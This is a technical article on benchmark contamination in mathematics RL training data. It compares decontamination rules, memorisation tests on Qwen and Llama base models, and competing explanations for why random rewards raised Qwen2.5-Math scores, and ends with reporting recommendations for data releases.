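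An existing search had produced 21,796 candidate pairs of a training item and a benchmark question. Xin sampled 594 of them across datasets, benchmarks and levels of similarity. Two reviewers labelled each sampled pair without seeing its scores, its dataset or each other's labels. They marked a pair as contamination if the two problems were equivalent or if the training item gave away the benchmark's solution. Versions of the same problem with different numbers did not count. The reviewers agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the other 63.

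Xin split the pairs into two sets before the labelling. The 448 calibration pairs were for choosing a similarity cut-off. The 146 held-out pairs test whether a rule works on new data, because they came from three other datasets and from benchmark questions that do not appear in the calibration set.

Of the eight rules, one uses exact matching, one uses word matching (which includes exact matches), and five add to word matching any pair above a similarity cut-off, which differs for each rule. The eighth, the judged rule, removes exact matches and pairs in which a language model had labelled the training problem as the same as the benchmark problem or as containing it. It also removes pairs that the model hadn't judged if they have very high word overlap, or a similarity of at least 0.95 and the same final answer.

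Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the rule flags. The table gives both for the held-out part, then the number of items each rule would remove from all 16 datasets. The last column comes from a separate sample of 80 items, described below.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed | Wrong removals in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
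| Exact matching | 100% | 7% | 82 | none removed |
| Word matching | 70% | 30% | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.98 | 70% | 30% | 1,106 | 1 of 4 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 | 1 of 5 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.85 | 28% | 97% | 7,701 | 19 of 25 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
| Judged | 98% | 98% | 1,314 | 0 of 6 |

Exact matching produces no false positives but misses almost all contaminated items. A cut-off of 0.80 finds almost all of them, but most of the items it flags are false positives. It would remove twelve times as many items as the judged rule, and its recall would be only about one percentage point higher.

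Xin's figures also show where lowering the cut-off stops being worthwhile. On the held-out data, adding a cut-off of 0.95 to word matching finds about 139 more true matches and only 5 more false ones. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 finds about 9 more true matches and 1,165 more false ones. (These counts are weighted, because each sampled pair stands for many others.)

But adopting 0.95 on this basis would be a mistake. In the calibration part, the same step from word matching to 0.95 added about 31 true matches and 63 false ones. Word matching alone had a precision of 18% there and 70% on the held-out data. A cut-off that works well on one collection of datasets can therefore fail badly on another. The judged rule had a precision of at least 95% on both the calibration and held-out data.

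Before the labelling, Xin set a target for choosing a cut-off of 90% precision on the calibration part, with every uncertain pair counted as an error. The best cut-off reached only 21%. Under the same count, the judged rule also missed the target, with 81% on the calibration part, though it reached 94% on the held-out part.

Judging pairs one at a time can overcount wrong removals, because a training item with one false match may also have a real match with another benchmark question. For the last column of the table, Xin therefore had reviewers check every candidate match for another 80 items, five from each dataset. A removal counted as wrong only if all the item's matches were false. At a cut-off of 0.80, 52 of the 59 sampled removals were wrong, and 2 more were unclear.

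This sample is too small to show that the judged rule is safe. Of the rule's six removals, five were definitely right and one was unclear. Even if one in five of the rule's removals were wrong, a sample of five would contain no wrong ones about a third of the time.

More importantly, the recall figures cover only contamination that the original search had already retrieved, so 98% does not mean that the judged rule finds 98% of all the leaked questions in these datasets. A paraphrase with little word overlap and a similarity below 0.80 never became a candidate. Huang and colleagues found many leaks at around 0.8 in their own search, so this search may have missed quite a few such paraphrases, although similarity scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable. The audit also covers only mathematics in English.

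It also does not show that unnecessary removals make a model worse, because Xin trained no models. Even the 0.80 rule removes less than 1% of the pool and barely changes each dataset's share of it. A developer with plenty of data might reasonably accept that loss to avoid missing a leak. The stronger objection to the rule is that, judging by the sample, most of the 16,067 items it removes are not contaminated, so that number should not be reported as a count of contaminated items.

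### What developers do in practice

The Rufus-Air team screened 9 million SFT examples and then screened each set of RL prompts the same way. For ten benchmarks, mostly of agents and instruction following, the team relied on the sampled eight-word phrases and removed 3,529 examples. It inspected unusually high match counts by hand and, in one case, kept 11,874 apparent matches with a single coding task because they came from standard software-testing code.

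The team searched the mathematics and science benchmarks more thoroughly because it considered leaks most likely there. It first checked every eight-word phrase and found 26 contaminated pairs. It then retrieved similar problems by embedding and read them, which confirmed another 42. The phrase search thus found only 38% of the 68 known pairs, not far from the 30% recall in Xin's audit. Most of the 68 were verbatim or lightly reformatted copies of AIME 2024 problems, so a phrase search can miss problems after even small changes in format.

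Those pairs involved 58 training examples, but the Rufus-Air team dropped 658, including every borderline case. The team deliberately chose to remove too many rather than too few, which sacrificed very little of a set of 9 million. Because the team reports both numbers, readers can see that 600 of the removals were precautionary.

In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) train models to solve mathematics problems with the help of code. They too combine word matching with embeddings. They first remove duplicates within the training data, then overlaps with the test sets, and finally the five training problems most similar to the test data, presumably five for each test question. They don't describe any step for judging the matches.

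Removing a fixed number of nearest neighbours is an odd criterion. If a test question has no match in the training data, all five removals are unnecessary, and if it has seven paraphrases, two remain. For a 30-question AIME exam, the rule removes at most 150 problems unnecessarily. For the RL problems, Luo and colleagues instead used a similarity threshold of 0.6. We can't tell from the thresholds alone whether this is stricter than Xin's 0.80, because Luo and colleagues used a different embedding model.

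Some projects search only for shared wording. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked the training set for *SRPO*, a method for training models on their own reflections, for 8-token sequences that also appeared in any of seven benchmarks. They found matches in three MATH-500 questions and none in the other benchmarks. The matches were common phrases, such as "find the value of x such that". Without those questions, the model scored 81.0% instead of 81.2%.

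The false alarms did no harm, and three questions out of 500 could hardly have changed the score anyway. The audit is much weaker evidence that the other questions are clean, since it can't detect paraphrases. It also found no matches for any of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, which is surprising because school word problems share many stock phrases.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked for overlap in *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs*, which presents a method for training small models to imitate larger ones. They used shared 6-grams to pick candidates, then a program to measure how closely two strings align. They classified 16 rows as near-certain matches with MATH-500 and 16 more as possible variants. They found 96 near-certain matches for OlympiadBench and none for five other benchmarks. Separating near-certain matches from possible variants lets readers who care only about copies ignore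 the variants.

Contamination sometimes goes unnoticed because nobody ran an adequate search. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the RL data of the open model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since corrected the error.

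### Do changed-number versions count as contamination?

Xin's reviewers treated changed-number versions as legitimate training problems, so the 52 wrong removals include these versions, along with problems that are only related to the benchmark question or have nothing in common with it. If changed-number versions counted as contamination, the similarity rules would look more precise and the judged rule would miss more of it.

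The argument for keeping training problems that differ from benchmark problems only in their numbers is that they don't reveal the answer. A model that has memorised 490 for the problem with 210 miles still has to calculate 300 for the one with 180. The purpose of mathematics training is to learn a method from examples and apply it to new numbers. Competition problems also reuse a limited number of templates, so a strict rule could remove a large part of the subject from the training set.

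The argument against them is that a benchmark is usually meant to measure something broader than skill at its own templates. If a model has practised the exact method behind each test question, its score is little evidence of how it would handle a problem that needs an unfamiliar method. A training problem may even supply the answer, as with the game from the Big-Math dataset, whose stored formula gives the benchmark's answer when n is 40.

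Spiesberger and colleagues provide the best evidence that such practice matters. They studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach a model enough to solve a particular test question even if the wording or details differ. This definition covers more than paraphrases and would include most versions of a question with changed numbers. They confirmed many semantic duplicates of programming problems in Olmo 3's training data, then ran several model developers' published filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

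They also trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require reasoning from clues, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and the gain was the same for questions whose duplicates the model had never seen. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates changed accuracy by less than three points. Accuracy did not improve on a related detective benchmark, but the model was close to guessing there, so that benchmark is a poor test of wider learning.

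The results varied widely between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, reworded and rearranged puzzles gave no clear benefit, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half from 46% to 54%. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so the gains seem to reflect better programming in general more than practice for one test.

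In a more realistic experiment, the researchers put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. The researchers had estimated this level of duplication from MBPP, which includes standard tasks such as flattening a nested list, and hard competition problems probably have far fewer duplicates.

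All of these experiments trained models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions instead of using RL, so it is unknown whether including benchmark problems with changed numbers in an RLVR dataset raises scores by a similar amount.

The disagreement is mostly about what a benchmark score should measure. Training on similar word problems is fair preparation if the developer claims that the model has become good at school word problems, but it makes the benchmark poor evidence that the model reasons better in general. The sensible course is to remove copies, paraphrases and problems that give away a benchmark answer, and to separately label versions of benchmark questions with changed numbers. The developer can then train on these versions and also report the score on the benchmark questions that have no such version in the training data.

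### What a data release should report

Depending on the rule, Xin's 16 datasets contain anywhere from 82 to 16,067 items to remove. A bare statement that a dataset has been decontaminated, or a single count of removals, is therefore of little use. A release should give:

1. The benchmarks that the developers searched for, with their versions and the date of the search. *K2-Horizon* describes a scan for 208 benchmarks but removals for only the 18 whose scores it reports, so a user who tests on one of the others needs to know that.
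2. The text they compared and how they normalised it, in particular whether they searched only the questions or the solutions too.
3. Every threshold, the embedding model, and the judge's model and instructions. A similarity of 0.80 means nothing without the name of the embedding model.
4. The number of candidates, confirmed matches and removals for each dataset and each benchmark. *MeditronFO* includes a table of removals in this form.
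5. The results of a manual check of a random sample of removals, and of another sample from just below the cut-off. The first gives an estimate of the unnecessary removals, and the second can reveal leaks that the rule missed.
6. The rule for changed-number versions and how many of them remain in the data.
7. The removed items themselves, each with the benchmark question it matched, so that others can apply a stricter or looser rule. Xin released the reviewed labels and each rule's removal decisions.

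## Testing whether the starting model remembers the benchmark

Developers can screen the problems they add to a model's training, but they rarely have the text someone else pretrained it on. Much RLVR research starts from Alibaba's Qwen models or Meta's Llama models, and both companies release the weights without that text. A developer therefore has to test the model itself to find out whether it was trained on a benchmark.

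### The partial-prompt test

The question about 2²⁴ that Qwen2.5-7B completed from its opening words comes from a partial-prompt test, which Wu and colleagues ran in 2025. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut each benchmark question after a fixed share of its text, such as 60%.
2. Give the model only this opening and let it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. Leave out the chat template, the markers that normally set off a user's message.
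3. Compare the continuation with the missing part of the question. The completion rate is the share of questions for which the two match exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct answer.
5. Repeat the test with another model, and with questions published after the model's release.

These are the completion rates when the models received 60% of each question:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
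|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only the beginnings of MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of them word for word, so it had almost certainly seen them before. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams make the cleanest comparison because they have the same style and length and differ mainly in date. The model completed six questions from the 2024 exam and none from the 2025 exam, which took place after the model's release.

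The choice of 60% matters because the last few words of a question are often easy to guess. With 80% of the question, Llama3.1-8B completes 17.8% of MATH-500 questions, and it and Qwen2.5-Math-7B each complete 5% of the new LiveMathBench questions. With 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completes 39.2% of MATH-500 questions, while Llama3.1-8B completes 0.6%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing 60% of the text, compared with 72.2% with the full text. On AIME 2024 it solved four problems with the full text and four with only 40% of it. Llama3.1-8B is a poor control because it answered only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 questions correctly, and 2.4% of the shortened ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, is a better control. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 15.0% when the questions were shortened, so it kept about a third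 of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. The 15.0% also suggests that a model can guess some answers from part of a question, perhaps because many answers are small whole numbers.

### What the test misses

Later training can hide what a model has memorised. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, the next generation, both as base models and in their finished form. These are the completion rates on MATH-500, again with 60% of the question:

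| Size | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6% | 7.4% |

The chat models started from the same pretraining as the base models, so they had seen the same questions. But they have since learned to respond to a text instead of continuing it, so a low completion rate from a chat model is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Among the base models, the completion rate rises with size. Qwen3-14B-Base also completed 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, but none of the Qwen3 models completed any from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

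The chat template has a similar effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly without the template, but only 20.2% with it. A developer who ran the test only in the usual chat format would see much less evidence of memorization.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of memorisation.

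An exact-match completion test can't detect whether a model was trained only on paraphrases of the benchmark questions or versions with changed numbers. The test is also poorly suited to questions that appeared only in RLVR data, because RLVR trains the model on its own responses, not on the text of the question. A high completion rate doesn't show how much of the model's score depends on memory.

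### Scores that rose with random rewards

Contamination in Qwen might have remained a minor concern if not for a puzzling result published a month earlier. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps of GRPO on problems from DeepScaleR, and varied only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and these were the gains:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) |
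|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | matching the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| One example | matching the key, with a single training problem | +26.0 |
| Wrong answers | matching a most common answer that is known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | having anything inside a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which responses are correct, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewards based on true answers. On AIME 2024, rewards based on true answers added 15.3 points, and the random, wrong-answer and format rewards each added about 10.

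The result depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues trained ten models from four families:

| Family | True answers | Wrong answers or format only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | large gain | large gain | large gain, slower in the smaller model |
| Qwen2.5 | clear gain | clear gain | no clear gain |
| OLMo 2 | clear gain | flat or worse | flat |
| Llama 3 | gain in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | little change or worse | little change or worse |

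In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled every training batch with copies of one problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 different problems produced the same score.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on another problem alone, the one that Shao and colleagues used for their one-example run. It asks for the speed of the wind that exerts a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The answer key has 12.8, so the reward favoured a less accurate answer. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8. The model learned to answer 12.8 within 100 steps, and its scores on other problems kept rising long after that. The model can't have learned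 much mathematics from this problem, since it could already do nearly all of it.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, still treats the question as open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Recalled answers

A model may have memorised the answers to many MATH-500 questions but often fail to give them, for example because the chat template disrupts its output or it rambles. Any training that makes such a model answer more directly will raise its score, whatever the reward. Wu and colleagues consider this the main explanation. It accounts for the difference between Qwen and Llama, since only Qwen shows signs of having memorised the benchmark.

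This explanation also fits the dates of the exams. On AIME 2025, which none of the models could have seen, rewards based on the true answers clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while the other rewards changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing on such a small exam.

Recall is a less likely explanation for the results on Minerva Math. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the benchmark's 272 questions in the partial-prompt test, yet Yan and colleagues found that scores on MATH-500 and Minerva Math changed the most after training with spurious rewards. Unless the model had memorised the Minerva Math answers without the questions, something other than recall must have raised its score on that benchmark.

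### The RandomCalculation experiment

If recall causes the gains, random rewards shouldn't help on problems that the model has never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. One five-step expression was

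$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592$$

Models rarely get all these decimals right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would nearly always be 0. For the runs with correct rewards, the researchers therefore graded each answer $a$ by its distance from the true value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

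(The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

With this reward, the model's average score exceeded the untrained model's score from the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random and wrong-answer rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format. These gains faded on ten-step problems.

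The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve a mathematically strong model on every task, but it isn't a fair comparison with MATH-500, for three reasons.

The first is how answers are scored. An answer of 8,586 to the expression above earns about 0.9998, although it leaves out the middle term. An answer of 8,500 earns 0.495. Both would count as wrong on MATH-500. This score can therefore rise with better estimates as well as with exact solutions, so the curves for the two benchmarks don't measure the same thing.

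The second is the skill required. Long arithmetic means doing many small steps without a mistake, while a competition problem usually depends on finding the right approach. If random rewards strengthen an approach that helps with competition problems, such as setting the problem out as a program, they might not help much with a chain of divisions.

The third test is how confident the model is in its answers. Wu and colleagues found that it gave high probabilities to the digits of its MATH-500 answers, while the probabilities for its answers to ten-step problems were spread widely around 0.5. They take the high probabilities as a sign of memory. But a model is also confident about easy problems that it can solve, so confidence alone can't distinguish remembering an answer from solving an easy problem.

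A fairer test would use new competition problems as difficult as those in MATH-500, with short exact answers and a reward of 1 or 0. LiveMathBench is new but much harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7% of it, compared with 72.2% of MATH-500. Yan and colleagues report that spurious rewards raised the model's LiveMathBench score only slightly. But because the model can solve so few of these problems, a useful habit would also have had little chance to raise the score.

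### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of recall in the model's internal activity. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards.

The researchers first measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each token of a text. As Qwen trained on wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that Qwen had become better at producing particular answers while its general grasp of the text got worse.

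Yan and colleagues copied activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and counted how often the untrained model gave the right answer. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research links to stored facts, restored more accuracy than copying the attention blocks. The effect stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening selected neurons in these layers raised or lowered the model's performance on contaminated benchmarks.

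This is good evidence that a small part of the network strongly influences the improved answers, but weaker evidence that those answers come from memory. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This definition would also include questions the model had answered correctly before training but without putting the answer in a box. Perplexity on answers would also fall if the model had only learned to state its answers more consistently.

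After the spurious training, Qwen also did better on the partial-prompt test for MATH-500 questions where its answers had gone from wrong to right. Its performance on LiveMathBench did not discernibly change. This more directly suggests that training made memorised material easier to retrieve, but it doesn't show how many of the 21 points came from that.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues proposed instead that training strengthens useful habits from pretraining. Their main example is writing Python. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short program. It cannot run the program, so it writes the output itself, 10.816653826391969, and then gives the correct answer, 3√13.

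Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain. When the model was rewarded for matching the true answers, the share with code rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words, which suggests that it was learning more than just to use code.

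The researchers also tested the habit directly, by making untrained models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." These are the MATH-500 scores:

| Model | Usual prompt | Starting with the Python sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

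Code thus helps the Qwen2.5-Math models and harms most of the others. This explains why random rewards might help one model and not another. If they strengthen whatever a model already does most, they help only when its most common approach is also its best. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but it was more accurate when it solved problems in words (61.5%) than in code (39.9%). Random rewards gave it no clear gain, and almost all of the gain from the rewards that did help came from problems on which it stopped writing code.

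Code can't fully explain the gains, though. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved, but when they restricted the wrong-answer reward in the same way, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before. They found that at least one other pattern, avoiding repetition, is also easy to strengthen. Rewarding any response that didn't repeat the same string more than ten times raised the Qwen2.5-Math scores too.

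Qwen's habit of writing code may also come from leaked material. When it completed a shortened question and went on to solve it, some of its solutions contained working Python, so it may have learned the questions and the code from the same pages. Shao and colleagues found that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in a question, which is evidence against simple recall. But it stopped using code when they retold the question as a different story. The model seems to have memorised a method for familiar wording, which is somewhere between recalling an answer and reasoning in general.

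### A starting score that was too low

The gains also look large because the starting score was low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on RL for reasoning, including those on spurious rewards and on one training example, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the models' developers or independent evaluations had. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model under a proper evaluation.

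Results from Shao and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues show how much the prompt alone can change the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Condition | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% |
| Untrained, a prompt from a popular RL project | 63.2% |
| Untrained, a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before the question | 68.8% |
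| Untrained, no chat template | 72.2% |
| After training with random rewards | 70.8% |
| After training with true answers | 78.5% |

The untrained model without a template did slightly better than the model trained on coin tosses, so random rewards didn't take the model beyond what it could already do. Training on true answers added about six points to the best untrained score, instead of 29. The 72.2% comes from Wu and colleagues, whose own score with the template, 50.6%, is close to the 49.4% in the first row.

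It is less clear that "format" is the right name for the difference. The extractor found an answer in 78.9% of responses with the default prompt and 84.1% with the Latin text. The share of extracted answers that were correct, $u$ in the equation accuracy = $q \times u$, rose from 62.6% to 81.8%, which accounts for most of the difference. If training had put an answer in every box and left $u$ at 62.6%, the score would have risen by about 13 points. That is close to the gain from the format reward, though this may be a coincidence, since the same model had gained 22 points at step 150. The gain from random rewards was much larger, at 21.4 points. The rest must come from other effects of a bad prompt, such as rambling, repetition or a worse choice of method.

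A low starting score also weakens the argument from the two AIME exams. Dropping the chat template, without any training, raised the model's average from 11.5% to 18.3% on AIME 2024 and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. So a better way of responding adds fewer points on the newer exam, because the model can solve fewer of its problems.

Wang and colleagues likewise attribute a large part of their gains to fixing the format, whether they trained on one example or the full training set. They think some examples, including the one about the sail, teach something beyond format. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score also rose by 27.4 points when they trained it without any reward, using only a term that makes a model's choice of words more varied. When so many unrelated changes give a similar gain, the most likely reason is that the starting score was unusually easy to improve.

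### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

None of this explains how rewards decided by a coin toss can push a model in a particular direction. With such rewards, a rollout's advantage is unrelated to its content and averages zero, so the upward and downward pushes on each token should cancel out. Shao and colleagues found a possible explanation in GRPO's clipping.

Let $R$ be the ratio that clipping limits, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Above 1 + ε, only the downward pushes remain, and below 1 − ε, only the upward ones. If $\mu$ is the average strength of the upward pushes, the net push on the token is

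$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } R < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le R \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } R > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

On average, then, clipping pulls tokens back towards the band. The width of the band depends on the probability at which the token started. With ε at 0.2, the limits are:

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
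| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

A token with probability 0.02 needs to rise by only 0.004 before the net push on it turns downward. A token at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so it never gets the downward push, though it still gets an upward one if it falls below 0.68. With this ε, the same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Over many updates, the model should therefore become more confident in whatever it already tends to write.

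Wu and colleagues also use clipping to support their own explanation. Clipping protects memorised answers if the model already gives them a high probability, but it doesn't protect the digits in the ten-step arithmetic problems, which have probabilities of around 0.5. Clipping explains how random rewards strengthen a behaviour but not which behaviour they strengthen, so it is compatible with both recalled answers and useful habits.

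To test the mechanism, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: they switched it off in the code, and in two other set-ups they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping but gave no reliable gain without it. A weakness of this comparison is that the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The runs with clipping switched off in the code made as many updates as usual, and some of them still reached high scores.

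Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, in June 2025. By February 2026, their revised summary presented clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute it. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping at 1 + ε can change the training objective, and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. For small updates, the leading term of the bound is

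$$\frac{\sqrt{2e\,(G-1)}}{\pi_{\min}}\;\eta\,\sqrt{L}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts per problem, $L$ their length, $\eta$ the size of the update and $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest probability that the model gives to any token. The bound shrinks with the size of the update, as they argue. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and gives most of them almost no probability, so dividing by $\pi_{\min}$ can make the bound enormous. The formula alone therefore doesn't rule out a large effect, and their case depends more on their experiments.

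In those experiments, clipping under random rewards lowered the entropy of the model's output, making it more predictable. This agrees with Shao and colleagues, who found that the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed about level without it. But Chen and colleagues also found that greater predictability isn't enough to improve accuracy. That fits the result of Wang and colleagues, whose model improved when training pushed it toward less predictable output.

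Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen reasoning model, as well as in Qwen2.5-Math. They attribute these gains to the model's initial accuracy. A model that is usually right produces few wrong responses, so random rewards rarely go to wrong ones, and training does less damage. This explains why stronger models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve. Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

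### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

The most recent evidence comes from OLMo 2, whose developers released many pretraining checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained these checkpoints with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the models can't have memorised.

One experiment directly tests the explanation based on initial accuracy. The researchers took a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected, task-focused text. They sampled responses from each, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards. Each combination had 16 runs:

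| Responses from | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, and something in the model itself must also matter.

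The run that rose to 80% was an outlier. It gained 66.5 points, while all 16 runs together gained 72, an average of 4.5 each. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The average gains in the last two rows depend much less on a single run. Random rewards can apparently lead to very different results from the same starting point, which may be why studies with few runs disagree. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which training with random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

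In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs. A mid-training checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems before this training, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the prompts contained only random tokens, no run ever scored above 23%.

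This is strong evidence against recall as a complete explanation, since neither the training prompts nor the test contained anything the model could have memorised. The result also fits the idea that the model was practising the format, because the instruction that made the difference specifies where to put the answer. Mao and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the instruction brings out abilities that the model has but doesn't yet use reliably. To separate the two explanations, one would need to score the same responses with an extractor that also accepts answers in other formats.

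The checkpoints fell into three stages. Early in pretraining, even true answers hardly helped. Later, true answers helped but random rewards didn't. From mid-training on, random rewards could also produce large gains. A model's current score is a poor guide to its stage. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true answers. Supervised training on text with the numbers masked put the checkpoints in a similar order, which suggests that clipping isn't essential to the pattern.

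The model can't have memorised the answers to the new problems, but it may have trained on similar problems, since mid-training text is selected partly to teach such tasks. The test used simple arithmetic problems and OLMo, so it can't show how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from recall. It does show that a gain from random rewards doesn't by itself prove contamination.

### Random rewards as a control

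The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a control. If a random reward raises a benchmark score nearly as much as a new method does, the score is poor evidence for the method, whichever explanation is right. One control run isn't enough, given how much the OLMo runs varied. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors.

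Before doing that, a developer can score the starting model with several prompts, including one without a chat template, and use the best result as the baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this baseline alone would have reduced the apparent 21.4-point gain from random rewards to slightly below zero.

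## Separating better answers from better formatting

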